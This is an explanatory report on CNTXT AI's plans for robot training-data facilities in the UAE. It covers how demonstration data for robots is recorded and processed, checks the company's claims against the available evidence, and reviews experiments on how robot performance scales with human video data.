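# CNTXT AI's robotics data facilities in the UAE

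## How robots learn from recordings of people at work

In October 2026, Mohammad Abu Sheikh, co-founder and chief executive of CNTXT AI, told the newspaper The National that the Abu Dhabi company would open several sites in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) to collect robot training data and train robots (Combs, *Robotics data and training facilities to open in UAE*, 2026). At least one should begin operating in November, according to a second-hand account of the interview (EconoTimes, *The National Reports CNTXT AI Plans UAE Robotics Data Expansion*, 2026).

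A robot data facility is a building with robots, recording equipment, paid operators and often mock rooms, and it produces recordings for customers who work on physical AI, meaning AI that controls machines in the physical world, such as robot arms and humanoids. These customers have to buy or make their data because there is no archive of robot movements comparable to the web text that language models learned from. Karl Pertsch, a robotics researcher at Berkeley and Stanford, says in Davison's *The data gap that's holding back robotics* that the largest datasets in robot research around 2023 contained a few tens of hours. Open X-Embodiment, a project in which 21 institutions pooled recordings from 22 kinds of robot, raised that to about 2,000 hours.

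### One towel, from recording to test

Imitation learning trains a machine on examples of a task instead of hand-written rules. It suits tasks like folding a towel, because a crumpled towel lies differently every time and a programmer could not write a rule for every shape. So a person folds towels while sensors record, and each recording, called a demonstration, becomes an example for the robot to imitate. Training on these demonstrations produces a policy, which is a model that turns what the robot senses into its next movement.

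*HandUMI* (2026), a paper on a gripper that a person wears on each hand, covers the whole process for towel folding. The researchers recorded 562 folds with no robot present. The first 101 took 19.3 minutes, or about 11.5 seconds each. Researchers also have to decide which folds to record. For *Simple-to-Complex Structured Demonstrations for Vision-Language-Action Learning* (2026), the collectors began with towels in three layouts (horizontal, vertical and slightly disordered) and gradually added messier ones, so that the policy would first learn to find and grasp the cloth reliably.

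Next, software has to align the recordings on one timeline, because cameras and motion sensors run on separate clocks and at different rates. It matches each image with the position of the hands at that instant and the movement that followed. If the images lag the motion readings by even a fifth of a second, a frame in which the jaws are still short of the cloth is paired with the command to close them, and the policy learns to close too early. CNTXT AI's job advertisement *Robotics data engineer* lists sensor calibration and timestamp alignment among the duties.

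A person or a program then labels the recording, at least with the name of the task. A policy that only folds towels does not need an instruction, and the simpler of the two policies in *HandUMI* takes none.

For training, the researchers gave that policy the views from two wrist cameras and 14 numbers describing the robot's two arms: twelve joint angles and two gripper settings between 0 and 1. Its output is a series of commands in the same 14 numbers. Write oₜ for what the sensors register at moment t, aₜ for the movement in the recording, and π for the policy. In its simplest form, training adjusts π to make this quantity small:

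average over all moments t of | π(oₜ) − aₜ |

The policy should predict the movement that the person made. The *HandUMI* policy predicts 100 commands at a time. This technique, called action chunking, makes the motion smoother and leaves fewer points where a new error can occur. The researchers held back a tenth of the recordings from training and kept the version of the policy that predicted those best.

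However, a policy that makes good predictions can still fail to fold a towel. During training, every image comes from a person's successful fold, but on the robot, each image depends on what the policy just did. A slight error can move the arm to a position that no demonstration covers, where the next prediction is likely to be worse. The last step is therefore a trial on a physical robot. The *HandUMI* robot made 20 attempts without help, with the towel placed at random within the area covered in training, and an operator judged each fold by eye. Twelve attempts succeeded, but with so few attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is 39% to 78%.

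Other teams define success differently, which makes success rates hard to compare. *MEVION* (2026), which describes a low-cost two-armed rig, reports collecting 15 demonstrations and achieving more than five successful runs in a row with the towel slightly shifted. Videos are even weaker evidence. *Unfolding Robotics* (2026), a recipe for a clothes-folding robot published by the AI company Hugging Face, notes that viewers sometimes cannot tell whether a robot is acting on its own or a hidden operator is driving it.

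### Teleoperation, egocentric recording and simulation

In teleoperation, a person steers a robot remotely while the system records the robot's sensors and movements. *TWIST2* (2025) describes one operator folding towels through a Unitree G1, a small humanoid. Looking through the robot's cameras, the operator found the towel, shook it open, pinched a corner, folded it in half and then in thirds or quarters, pressed the crease and set the towel aside. Such recordings are especially useful because they don't have to be converted for the robot. They already contain its joint movements, its camera view and the commands that produced the motion. NVIDIA's guide *Data Collection for VLA* describes one such system, whose software saves the robot's state, the operator's body poses and the camera images together.

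Teleoperation can also capture touch, if the robot has the sensors for it. Hao-Shu Fang of the University of Maryland built RH20T, a dataset of more than 110,000 robot sequences that record force, touch and sound across about 150 tasks, such as plugging in USB cables and cutting vegetables. Fang told Davison that such data let a model learn when contact happens and how it develops, which images alone cannot show. Teleoperation data tend to lack variety, because someone must bring a robot to every kitchen or warehouse recorded.

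It is also slow. Toloka, a company that sells training data, says an hour of work yields one hour of data, and that hour requires both a robot and an operator. The *TWIST2* humanoid could fold only three towels in a row, a limit the researchers attribute to its motors overheating.

In egocentric recording, a person does the task without a robot, wearing cameras and often motion sensors that capture video and movement data from that person's viewpoint. In another job advertisement, *Robotics Data Collector (Pakistan)*, CNTXT AI seeks people to record set scenarios with head-mounted, handheld or robot-mounted cameras, along with motion sensors and depth cameras, and to check the files for gaps and misaligned sensors. People work at their normal speed and in places where no one would install a robot, and a hundred of them can record at once.

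An episode in Ropedia's *Xperience-10M* (2026), a 10,000-hour dataset of such recordings, may include six video streams, sound, depth, the camera's path, the motion of both hands and the whole body, and captions. The dataset does not list grip force. Video of fingers closing on a towel and creasing the cloth hints at the pressure but doesn't measure it, and a hand around an egg looks much like a hand around a stone of the same size. The positions are also partly estimated, and Ropedia warns that its depth and motion data may contain errors.

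Recording people at work reduces spending on robots but adds some processing costs. *Xperience-10M* takes up about a petabyte, or roughly 100 gigabytes per hour of recording, and software or people must go through all of it before a robot can learn from it.

Researchers disagree about how much robots can learn from recordings of people. Fang wants to fit people with sensors for touch and body position as well as cameras, and expects robot data to grow much faster that way. Pertsch told Davison that "human data alone is not a silver bullet", because the data for fine control still has to come from robots. He expects data from robots to become cheap once they earn money by working while they record. Both accept that ordinary video is incomplete, but they differ on whether better sensors on people can supply what is missing.

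Simulation replaces the physical scene with a computed one. A person can still demonstrate the task, as in DART, a system described by the research institute IAIFI. The operator uses a smartphone or an augmented-reality headset to steer a simulated robot that runs on remote computers, so nobody has to own a robot or put the objects back after each attempt. Other simulations generate the data without a human demonstrator. *FoldNet++* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses key points marked on a thousand virtual T-shirts and rules that move a robot's grippers from point to point, which produced 120,000 episodes for six kinds of robot.

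A simulator can output the exact position of every object and the force at every contact, but these values are only as accurate as its physics. Cloth is hard to simulate because it bends everywhere at once and rubs against itself. Unlike teleoperation, simulation costs most at the start, because building the virtual objects and scenes takes skilled work. After that, another thousand episodes cost little more than computing time. A related method uses a video model to generate new robot recordings from a few real ones. In *R²D²*, NVIDIA credits this method with the development of a humanoid model in 36 hours instead of the months that manual data collection would have taken.

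According to EconoTimes, CNTXT AI argues that simulation alone does not give robots the varied examples of real tasks they need. The company sells real recordings, so it has a commercial interest in this claim. But Chen and colleagues report success rates above 90% on real T-shirts after training only on simulated data.

### Why a robot cannot simply replay a person

A human hand has more than twenty joints, while a common robot gripper has two jaws that open and close. Human and robot arms also differ in length and in where they bend, and a camera on a person's forehead records the table from an angle that the robot's cameras may not have. A raw recording of a person folding a towel therefore contains no commands that a robot could carry out.

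Software has to construct the commands. It first estimates the hand's position and orientation in three dimensions from the images. It then converts the hand into an imaginary gripper, for instance by using the point between thumb and forefinger as the gripper's position and the distance between them as its opening. Finally, it looks for joint angles that would put the arm's gripper in that position and orientation, a step called inverse kinematics. If q stands for the joint angles and f(q) for the gripper position and orientation they produce, the software must find a q for which f(q) matches the target x. An arm with seven joints usually has infinitely many solutions, but it has none if the target is out of reach. One standard method, damped least squares, adjusts q in small steps, each chosen to reduce the gap between f(q) and x while penalising large changes in the joint angles, which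 keeps the arm from lurching.

The last conversion, from gripper to joints, can be very accurate. The notes to *aw_robot_joint_hcp*, a small public dataset, report a worst error of 1 millimetre and 0.35 degrees for a companion set of recordings that people made with handheld grippers. That figure doesn't include errors from earlier steps. If the first step put the hand two centimetres from its true position, inverse kinematics will reproduce that error.

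*HandUMI* avoids much of the trouble through its hardware. The person works with jaws instead of bare fingers, so there is no hand shape to convert. The robot carries the same cameras at the same positions relative to its grippers, so the views match. The researchers could replay converted recordings on the real arms as a check. But the arms move blindly during a replay and miss the towel if it has shifted by the width of a hand, so the recordings are used to train a policy.

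### What words and annotators add

A vision-language-action model is a policy that takes camera images and a text instruction and outputs robot movements. Developers usually start with a model that has already learned to connect pictures with text, then train it further on robot demonstrations. The same model can attempt many tasks, and Hugging Face's *LeRobot Community Datasets* (2025) gives examples ranging from "grasp the cube" to folding laundry. It still tends to need examples for the particular robot it will control. The second policy in *HandUMI* was a vision-language-action model. It folded no towels before training on the new recordings, and 7 in 20 attempts afterward.

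Camera footage doesn't come with written descriptions, so people have to add them. For the towel, an annotator might mark the second at which the grasp ends and the fold begins, name each action and its object, outline the cloth, and flag the attempt in which a corner slipped. Without that flag, a policy trained on the slip will imitate it as readily as the good folds. CNTXT's *Careers* page advertises full-time jobs for vision-language-action annotators in several countries, and CNTXT AI also wants its data engineer to set up the labelling of objects, human poses, robot joints and tasks.

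Software is taking over part of the labeling. Hugging Face's *Annotation Pipeline* describes a tool that uses a vision-language model to label each episode with subtasks, plans, and questions and answers about the images. People would then spend more time checking labels than writing them, though a model that mislabels the moment when the jaws touched the cloth will repeat that error across thousands of episodes.

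### What one record holds

Two formats have become common for finished data. One belongs to LeRobot, Hugging Face's open software library for robot learning. Hugging Face describes it as pairing video files with tables of the robot's states and actions. The other is RLDS (Reinforcement Learning Datasets), which researchers at Google developed and Open X-Embodiment uses. It stores an episode as a sequence of steps, each containing the sensor readings and the robot's next action.

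The dataset *aw_robot_joint_hcp* gives a sense of scale. It has 60 teleoperated episodes in the LeRobot format and 22,247 frames at 15 frames a second, so an average episode lasts about 25 seconds. Each frame has 14 joint positions, seven for each arm, and five small images, one from the head and two from each wrist. A single moment of a towel fold would look like this in the two formats:

| Content | LeRobot | RLDS |
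|---|---|---|
| Camera views | A frame in each camera's video file | Images inside the step's "observation" |
| Arm and gripper positions | The "state" entry in a table row | Numbers inside the "observation" |
| Next movement | The "action" entry in the same row | The step's "action" |
| "Fold the towel in half" | A task number that points to a list of instructions | A text field, where the dataset has one |
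| Place in the episode | Time, frame number and episode number | Order of the steps, with marks on the first and last |
| Success or failure | An optional extra column | A "reward" value |

Neither format requires a force reading, although both have room for one. CNTXT AI's advertisement for an engineer to handle robot data lists force and torque sensors, while the one for collectors in Pakistan lists only cameras, motion sensors and depth cameras. The "action" entry matters even more. In teleoperation, it holds the commands that the robot carried out. A recording of a person folding a towel at home contains no robot commands, so any values in that entry are estimates.

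## What CNTXT AI has announced and what its records confirm

CNTXT AI worked on Arabic-language software before it moved into robotics. It prepares and labels data for AI developers, builds AI systems for businesses and governments, and sells Munsit, an Arabic speech model. Abu Sheikh is a Jordanian who lives in Dubai. *Mohammad Abu Sheikh and the Art of Being Understood* (2026), an admiring profile by YesPress, describes Kitab, a café he started in Jordan at sixteen, then a delivery kitchen in the café's spare space and later businesses in education and audio.

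The robot plans became public in stages in October and November 2026. Almost every figure comes from the company. Several outlets reprinted its text or followed it closely, so articles that give the same figure may all share one source.

### From the June funding round to the November plan

In June 2026, CNTXT AI closed a $60 million Series A, usually the first large round that a start-up raises from professional investors. AI71 and BlueFive Capital co-led the round, according to the press release, which the start-up news site Wamda published as *CNTXT AI closes $60 million Series A to deploy secure AI infrastructure*. AI71, an Abu Dhabi company that builds AI for particular industries, had already bought LocAI, one of Abu Sheikh's earlier companies. It therefore knew him well, so its investment is a less independent endorsement than one from an investor with no ties to him. BlueFive manages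 $7.4 billion in assets, according to *CNTXT AI raises $60 million to deploy sovereign AI globally* in Middle East AI News.

The company said it would spend the money on product development, new markets and secure AI systems for businesses and governments. It did not mention robots in the release, although it had been hiring for robotics since at least February.

On 19 October, the company announced that it had passed $300 million in committed revenue, money that customers have agreed to pay but that it may not yet have earned or received. It credited demand from AI developers, large enterprises and American hyperscalers (the firms that run the biggest cloud data centres), CairoScene reported in *UAE-Based CNTXT AI Tops Dh1.1 Billion in Committed Revenue* (2026). CNTXT AI had also opened its first US office, in the San Francisco Bay Area, and planned to hire a commercial team of 15 to 25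 people in the country within a year. This time the company also mentioned robots, saying it operated robotics training facilities and a network for recording real work that covered more than 300 "use cases", a term that could mean tasks, workplaces or customers' projects.

Abu Sheikh's interview with Combs appeared on 30 October. EconoTimes, which gives the fullest account of the interview's figures, reported that the company would put up to $50 million into robot hardware, distribution and sites in the US and the Middle East. The National also cited a company release that described 30,000 square feet (about 2,800 square metres) of robotics data facilities in Dubai and Abu Dhabi, less than half a football pitch in total. Abu Sheikh told the newspaper that the sites would fully support the UAE's AI sovereignty, meaning its control over the data, models, equipment and skills on which its AI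 depends.

A longer statement followed on 19 November. The Jordanian outlet Al-Anbat, in *CNTXT AI تتعهد باستثمار أكثر من 180 مليون درهم* (2026), and the Dubai newspaper Al Bayan, in *«سنتكست إيه آي» تستثمر 183 مليون درهم لتطوير الذكاء الاصطناعي المادي* (2026), ran much of the same wording that day, so both probably worked from one company text. Al-Anbat's headline calls the money a pledge. Al Bayan reported an investment of $50 million, or 183 million dirhams, without the words "up to". Three weeks earlier the figure had been an upper limit, and neither article explains the change.

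According to Al Bayan, the sites in Dubai and Abu Dhabi will contain mock homes and workplaces, along with areas for collecting data, testing robots and preparing them for real working conditions. CNTXT AI also relies on 500 partner companies, including factories and hotels, that let it make recordings and test robots on their premises. It claims to have more than 100,000 contributors in over 20 countries who record everyday tasks in manufacturing, hospitality, logistics and healthcare.

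The partner companies supply CNTXT AI with recordings now and are the obvious places to put the finished robots later. Abu Sheikh said in the November statement that the next stage was to speed up deploying robots at scale, and the October list of spending included distribution. Some of the $50 million may therefore go towards placing robots with customers, which would leave less for recording.

How much of the money will go to the UAE is unknown, because neither EconoTimes nor Al Bayan breaks it down by country, or even between the United States and the Middle East. Neither says where the money comes from. If it comes from the June round, it would use five-sixths of that round for a purpose the June release didn't mention. It could also come from customers' payments or a new investor.

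### KLKT, KPTUR and the path to checked data

The names KLKT and KPTUR are presumably clipped spellings of "collect" and "capture". KLKT is a phone app. CNTXT AI's *Get paid for everyday tasks, from your phone* offers it to anyone aged 18 or over in the countries where the app stores carry it, and advertises two open tasks. One is to photograph pages of handwritten Arabic with at least 50 words each. The other, which is the only one that produces material for robots, is to film everyday activities at home with the phone on a head strap. The filming requires an iPhone 11, Pixel 6, Galaxy S21 or newer.

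KPTUR is a recorder worn on the head and wrist. Al Bayan says it is meant to capture how people move, handle objects and complete physical tasks. A wrist sensor could keep tracking the hand when it is behind a box or out of the camera's view, which a phone on the forehead cannot do. Al Bayan does not list KPTUR's sensors or say how accurate it is or how many devices are in use, so it is unclear how much of the company's data comes from KPTUR and how much from phones.

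Software has to estimate finger positions from phone video, which matters to a buyer. According to the November statement, CNTXT AI is still developing motion capture and teleoperation.

Put together, the company's descriptions give this sequence:

1. A contributor chooses a task in the app, reads the instructions, records it and submits the file.
2. Software checks the file and a person then reviews it. The KLKT page lists blurry or dark photos, duplicates and disregard for the instructions among the usual reasons for rejection.
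3. Annotators mark the actions and objects in the recordings of people at work.
4. The company checks the quality and origin of the data and prepares it in technical formats that include LeRobot and RLDS.

CNTXT AI pays collectors only for accepted hours, meaning hours of recording that pass review. Accepted hours are also the most useful measure of the operation's size, but the company has not given a total in any of these announcements, or the share of submissions it rejects. If each of 100,000 contributors had supplied one accepted hour, CNTXT AI would hold ten times as many hours as *Xperience-10M*. It might hold much less if most of them signed up, tried one task and left, since "contributor" could include such people.

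According to the November statement, contributors use KLKT to document work in factories, hotels, logistics and healthcare, but the activities requested on the app's public page are household ones. Both can be true, because the app shows different tasks in different countries and CNTXT AI may send workplace tasks to its partners' staff. Still, the page is much stronger evidence for recordings made at home than for recordings made in hospitals or warehouses.

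The file formats count modestly in the company's favour, because a customer that uses LeRobot or RLDS can load such data with little extra work. The format does not affect whether the positions in the file are correct.

### Traces outside the announcements

Job advertisements are the best evidence beyond the press statements. CNTXT AI writes them too, so they are not fully independent, but a company has less reason to exaggerate to an engineer who will soon see the laboratory than to a newspaper. Around 8 February 2026, CNTXT AI was advertising in Bristol for a robotics data engineer. The advertisement mentions the company's "robotics lab" and data from humanoid robots, four months before the funding round and eight months before the interview.

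CNTXT AI has also advertised for people to make the recordings. One post is part-time and on-site in Riyadh, and another, *Robotics Data Collector (Lebanon)*, is full-time in Beirut. Both involve hands-on work with robotic systems and sensors, so some recording with robots may already be under way outside the UAE. With the Pakistani post described earlier, the advertisements cover three countries. This is consistent with a regional network of collectors, but falls well short of showing that it covers 20 countries or includes 100,000 people.

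CNTXT's careers page lists 57 open roles, including a lead robotics engineer in Abu Dhabi responsible for the robots, sensors and operators. Many of the other roles are hourly contracts for remote work, and one listing can recruit any number of people, so the number of listings doesn't show how many people the company employs. CNTXT is also advertising for its first dedicated security employee. This is late for a business that sells secure AI systems to governments, and it suggests that the company's sales have grown faster than its organisation.

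The table sorts the main claims by the support they have.

| Claim | Support beyond the company's own word | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| $60 million funding round | Executives of both lead investors endorse it in the release | Confirmed |
| A business in robot training data | Job advertisements since February 2026, in several countries | Confirmed |
| 100,000 contributors in over 20 countries | Advertisements for collectors in three countries | Company only |
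| 500 partner companies | No partner named | Company only |
| 300 use cases | No list | Company only |
| KPTUR recorder | No specifications or outside test | Company only |
| US patent application | No application number | Company only |
| Investment of $50 million | No robot supplier or builder named | Company only; UAE share unclear |
| Over $300 million in committed revenue | No customer named | Company only; measure unclear |
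| A working site in Dubai | The "robotics lab" in the February advertisement, which has no address | Unclear |
| First new site open in November | No news report of an opening | Unclear |

"Confirmed" in the first row means only that investors' statements, published in a release from CNTXT AI itself, show that the funding round took place. Wamda quotes Reda Nidhakou, an AI71 board member, and Hazem Ben-Gacem, the founder of BlueFive, and neither mentions robots. In June they supported a company that handles data and AI for businesses and governments, so their support is hard to count as backing for the robot sites.

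Named customers would be stronger evidence, but the announcements don't name any. Middle East AI News lists Oracle, NVIDIA and Amazon Web Services as technology partners, but none of them appears as a customer for robot recordings. A technology partner may supply chips or cloud computing to CNTXT AI, or sell alongside it, without buying anything from it. CNTXT AI may still have customers, since buyers of training data often want secrecy because a purchase can reveal what a laboratory is working on. But without names, outsiders can't ask a customer whether the data was any good.

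CairoScene reported in October that CNTXT AI had filed a US patent application related to preventing "diversity collapse", the company's name for the failure of robots trained on narrow data to cope with changed conditions. Al Bayan described the application's subject in November as a method for dealing with the problem. Neither report gives an application number, a filing date or an inventor, so the application is hard to check. The US patent office normally publishes an application 18 months after its earliest filing date and does not publish provisional applications, so a recent filing could exist without appearing in public records.

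Even a published patent application would prove little about whether varied recordings make robots more adaptable. Filing one requires a description and a fee, and an examiner decides later whether the method is new enough to patent. Experiments have tested the effect of varied recordings, but they are unrelated to any CNTXT AI filing.

### What the $300 million measures

The largest number in the announcements is the least clear. In English it is called "committed revenue", which sounds like the total value of signed contracts, but two Arabic reports from October suggest it may be a rate. The headline of Khaberni's *CNTXT AI تتخطى حاجز الـ300 مليون دولار في معدل الإيرادات التعاقدية* (2026) refers to a "rate" of contracted revenue. Saraya's *رائد الأعمال الأردني محمد أبو شيخ يقود CNTXT AI* has "contracted revenue" in its headline but "rate" in the summary below.

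A rate would normally mean income per year, in which case customers have committed to pay about $25 million a month. If the figure is instead the total value of contracts that run for, say, five years, it comes to $60 million a year. The Arabic word may simply be a loose translation, and the total value seems more likely for a company that had raised a $60 million Series A only four months before. This is an outsider's guess, and audited accounts could show that it is wrong.

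On either reading, the share of the $300 million that comes from robotics is unknown. Khaberni attributes the growth to data products, Arabic language models and robot training. CNTXT AI could have won most of its commitments by labelling text for language models. The total would then be evidence that the company can sell data, but very little evidence of demand for robot training data such as recordings of people folding towels.

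The company's customer claims have also changed. In June, it claimed more than 250 enterprises and 150,000 users for Munsit, its speech model. In October, it claimed twice as many Munsit users, over 300,000, but used the figure of more than 250 for government and enterprise customers of the whole company. This may be a coincidence, or someone may have reused the old number. It is a reason to be careful with the 500 partners and 300 use cases, which have no earlier figures to compare them with.

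### Founding date and home city

Sources differ on when CNTXT AI was founded and by whom. Wamda gives the year as 2023, while CairoScene and a photo caption in Combs's article give 2024. Wamda's date appears in the site's own summary, above a release that gives no year. Abu Sheikh may have begun work in 2023 and registered the company in 2024. The June release names only Mohammad Abu Sheikh as founder, but YesPress also lists Hassan Abu Sheikh as a co-founder, which is consistent with Mohammad's current use of the title "co-founder".

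*UAE's CNTXT AI Raises $60 Million to Expand Sovereign AI Globally* (SceneNow, June 2026) calls the company Dubai-based, but CNTXT AI gives Abu Dhabi as its base. The KLKT page names the legal entity as CNTXT-FZCO. FZCO is a suffix, common in Dubai, for companies in free zones, which are business districts with their own registration rules. A company can be registered in Dubai and have its headquarters in Abu Dhabi, so both descriptions may be accurate. The register entry for CNTXT-FZCO should show where and when the company was incorporated, and perhaps who owns it.

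These are minor points for the robot plan, except for the company's age. At two or three years old, CNTXT AI has little history of running physical sites. Its record so far is mostly in data and software, which is different work from renting floor space, maintaining robots and supervising operators.

### Whether the first site has opened

CNTXT AI may already have had a site in Dubai when Abu Sheikh spoke of one opening in November. EconoTimes found that the company's careers page described a Dubai collection facility and a plan for another site that would roughly double the hours delivered each month. The page gave no location or date for the additional site and did not link it to the expansion reported in The National. Another version of the page, the one with 57 roles, doesn't mention a Dubai facility. The October release referred to robotics training facilities in the present tense but,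 according to EconoTimes, did not specify UAE locations.

The simplest explanation is that CNTXT AI has been running a smaller operation, perhaps the "robotics lab" in the February advertisement, and that the November site was to be the first of a new and larger set. If so, the 30,000 square feet might include space already in use, and the expansion would be smaller than it looks. The company has promised to double its monthly hours but has not published the baseline, so the promise doesn't help establish the scale.

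The company may also be describing facilities as existing while it is still building them. The November statement gives some support to this. On 19 November, Al Bayan reported that CNTXT AI was working on establishing its specialised facilities in Dubai and Abu Dhabi. The phrase covers all the sites at once, so one could already have opened. But the article mentions no working site, and a company publicising a $50 million investment had good reason to mention one, so most likely none of the new sites was open that day.

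Searches of English and Arabic news found no report of an opening since. The site may have opened late in the month without publicity, or the opening may have been delayed. A delay of a few weeks would be normal for a building project and would be little evidence about the plan as a whole. An address, a licence for the premises or a dated account by a visitor would show whether the site has opened. The picture above the EconoTimes article, of a robot arm at work in a Dubai data collection facility, is not evidence of an opening because it is captioned as AI-generated.

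## Experiments on whether more recordings make better robots

In the interview with Combs, Abu Sheikh said that data is now a main obstacle for robots, along with hardware. Roboticists have argued this since at least 2024, claiming that robots have far less data than language models had. Some add that recordings of people can make up the difference. CNTXT AI's business depends on both claims.

### The 100,000-year data gap

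In *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics* (2025), Berkeley roboticist Ken Goldberg estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train large vision-language models. The largest robot dataset reported by then held about one year of recordings, which a team of people and robots had collected in less than a year. At a rate of one year of data per year, robots would need 100,000 years to catch up.

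Goldberg doesn't give the word counts or the reading speed, but a similar figure is easy to reach. If a model learned from 15 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models process, and each is worth three quarters of a word, it learned from 11.25 trillion words. Someone reading 240 words a minute, day and night, would get through about 126 million words a year and finish in roughly 89,000 years.

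The last step is the weakest, because collection rates don't stay fixed. The robotics company Generalist AI had 270,000 hours of recordings, or about 31 years, by November 2025 and was adding more than 10,000 hours a week, according to its *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*. At that pace, one company would need about 1,700 years to reach Goldberg's total, which is still impractically long but a sixtieth of the original estimate. A useful robot also may not need as much data as a chatbot, and Goldberg offers no evidence that it does.

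Goldberg counts only video paired with a robot's motor commands, but most of the growth in the newer totals comes from people wearing cameras or sensors. If those hours are excluded, the gap has narrowed much less. Goldberg doubted that internet video, at least, would count, because software could not recover finger movements from it precisely enough. He proposes combining machine learning with conventional engineering, putting robots to work soon and saving what they record. Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded, collected 22 years of data in four years from machines that sort packages. This approach suits Ambi's business and would leave less work for paid data collectors.

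### Brooks's objection about touch

In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), the roboticist Rodney Brooks says he thinks companies are collecting the wrong data, in which case more of it won't help. The humanoid makers Figure and Tesla plan to train their robots on video of people at work. Brooks objects that hands depend on touch, which video doesn't record. The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, including about 1,000 at the tip of each finger, and the muscles also sense force. He cites an experiment from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After an anaesthetic numbed her fingertips, she fumbled, failed to pick up a match that had fallen on the table, and took four times as long.

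Brooks also argues that learning from huge datasets worked for speech, images and text because engineers already knew how to record and transmit those signals so that a person at the other end could understand them. Telephone engineers, for instance, had worked out which parts of a voice must survive compression. Nobody has a comparable way to record touch and play it back, so a learning system has nothing suitable to learn from.

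The match experiment supports a weaker conclusion than the one Brooks draws. The woman still lit the match, using her eyes and the feeling in the rest of her hand, so numb fingertips made her slow and clumsy but did not stop her. Brooks also quotes his colleague Benjie Holson, who accepts that a robot can fold towels without a sense of touch and with a precision of only one to three centimetres. The dispute is therefore about harder work, such as buttoning a shirt or handling small parts. Brooks has a commercial interest in it, since his company builds wheeled warehouse robots and competes with humanoid makers for investors.

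### EgoScale and its law

Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *EgoScale*, tested training on video of people for this harder kind of task. In a broad first phase called pretraining, they trained a vision-language-action model on 20,854 hours of head-camera video, most of it filmed in ordinary homes, shops and workshops. Software estimated the wearer's wrist movements and converted the finger positions into joint angles for a robot hand with 22 movable joints. They then trained the model on demonstrations by the robot itself, 100 for most tasks, in a phase called post-training.

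The robot was a Galaxea R1 Pro, a wheeled humanoid with two such hands. It had to roll up a T-shirt, separate one card from a deck and slot it into a holder, move fruit with tongs, unscrew bottle caps, and transfer liquid with a syringe. The researchers trained each version of the policy twice and gave each copy 10 attempts per task, or 16 for the bottles, so most scores are based on 20 attempts. Pretraining on human video improved average task completion by more than 55% over training from scratch.

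To see whether the amount of video mattered, they repeated the pretraining with 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 10,000 and 20,000 hours. They then measured the validation loss, which is the model's error on recordings held back from training. Here it was the mean squared error in predicting wrist and hand movements in 2,000 unseen episodes of human video. The results fit this equation:

L = 0.024 − 0.003 · ln(D)

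L is the loss and D is the amount of video. The paper defines D in hours, but the equation would then give a negative loss above about 3,000 hours, which is impossible for a squared error. With D in thousands of hours it gives 0.024 at 1,000 hours and 0.015 at 20,000, so thousands are almost certainly what the researchers meant. Doubling the data has the same effect in either unit:

L(2D) − L(D) = −0.003 · ln(2) ≈ −0.0021

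Each doubling therefore removes about 0.0021 from the loss, but takes twice as many additional hours as the one before. Going from 1,000 to 2,000 hours takes 1,000 more hours, and going from 20,000 to 40,000 takes 20,000. This makes an hour of recordings worth less to a customer who already has many. An extra 1,000 hours would lower the loss by 0.0021 for a laboratory that has 1,000 hours, but by only 0.00015 for one that has 20,000. The law must also stop holding eventually, because it predicts a loss of zero at about 3 million hours.

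The fit is extremely close, with an R² of 0.9983 (1 would be perfect), though it is easy to fit a line with two adjustable numbers closely to only five points. The robot also improved, which matters more. Average task completion, which gives partial credit, rose from 0.30 with 1,000 hours to 0.71 with 20,000, a little under 0.1 per doubling. Zheng and colleagues say that the loss closely tracked completion, and the two did move together across the five models. But they don't give a correlation coefficient, and five models on one robot can't show that the same loss would predict success on another robot.

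A much smaller set of recordings also made a large difference. For 344 tabletop tasks, the team recorded about 50 hours of people and 4 hours of the robot, with matching cameras and viewpoints. People wore gloves and trackers that measured their hands directly. After training on this set as well, the model learned to fold a shirt from one robot demonstration and 100 human ones, with a reported success rate of 88%. The rate for unscrewing water bottles was 55%. Models that lacked either the 20,000-hour set or the matched one failed.

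The survey *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) raises the question of how much of the gain depends on using a robot hand so similar to a human one. The EgoScale paper provides a partial answer. On a Unitree G1 with three-fingered hands, pretraining on human data raised success by more than 30 percentage points on both tasks tested, after some additional training on data from that robot. A two-jawed gripper is even less like a human hand. Most of the EgoScale team worked at NVIDIA, which sells computers and software for robots and benefits if larger datasets require more computing.

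### Whether the trend holds elsewhere

Several groups have since found the same pattern with other models. In *HumanScale* (2026), the error on robot recordings fell steadily as human video grew from 100 to 5,000 hours, again in proportion to the logarithm of the hours. The fit was looser, with an R² of 0.86 for tasks the model had practised and 0.94 for new ones. *EgoStudy* (2026) pretrained two types of model on 1% to 100% of its human video and tested both on recordings from two robots. The error fell with more video in all four combinations of model and robot, but a lower error doesn't guarantee success on a robot.

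Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Open-HumanWAM*, measured success directly, mostly in simulation. They pretrained models on 100 to 50,000 hours of human video, then gave them 50 robot demonstrations for each of 50 two-armed tasks. Each model made 50 attempts per task, or 2,500 in each test condition, far more than is practical on a physical robot.

Human video helped the better of their two designs almost only when the surroundings differed from those in the demonstrations. In identical surroundings, the design succeeded 87.9% of the time without human video and between 87.4% and 89.0% with it. When the researchers changed the backgrounds and table surfaces, success was 29.2% without human video, 49.1% with 100 hours and 73.2% with 50,000. The first 100 hours added 20 points, and the next 49,900 added 24, or about 2.7 points per doubling. Returns diminished here too, but they had not stopped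 at 50,000 hours.

On physical robots, the same model succeeded in 67.5% of attempts at four tasks with a new tablecloth and new lighting, compared with 2.5% without human video. The gain was much smaller in a harder test, in which the team tried a related model on 20 real tasks without any demonstrations of them. Trained on 14,600 hours of robot data, the model succeeded 20.0% of the time, and adding 45,900 hours of human video raised that to 30.5%.

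Ma and colleagues took more than four fifths of their 50,000 hours from internet video, with software estimating the hand positions. Goldberg expected this kind of source to be too imprecise, a doubt that now looks too strong. They kept less than half of the 104,000 hours in their sources, after removing idle stretches and footage with hidden hands or unstable tracking. A customer of CNTXT AI could filter accepted hours in the same way, and would then pay for some that it never used.

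The largest results come from Generalist, which sells access to its models. Its law has a different form:

L(D) = (D_c / D)^α

D_c and α are constants fitted to each set of tasks. Under this law, each doubling of the pretraining data cuts the error by a fixed percentage, and the error never reaches zero. If α were 0.1, for example, each doubling would cut the error by about 7%. The company says success on real robots also rose with more pretraining data, in blind comparisons after 5.6 hours of practice on the tasks.

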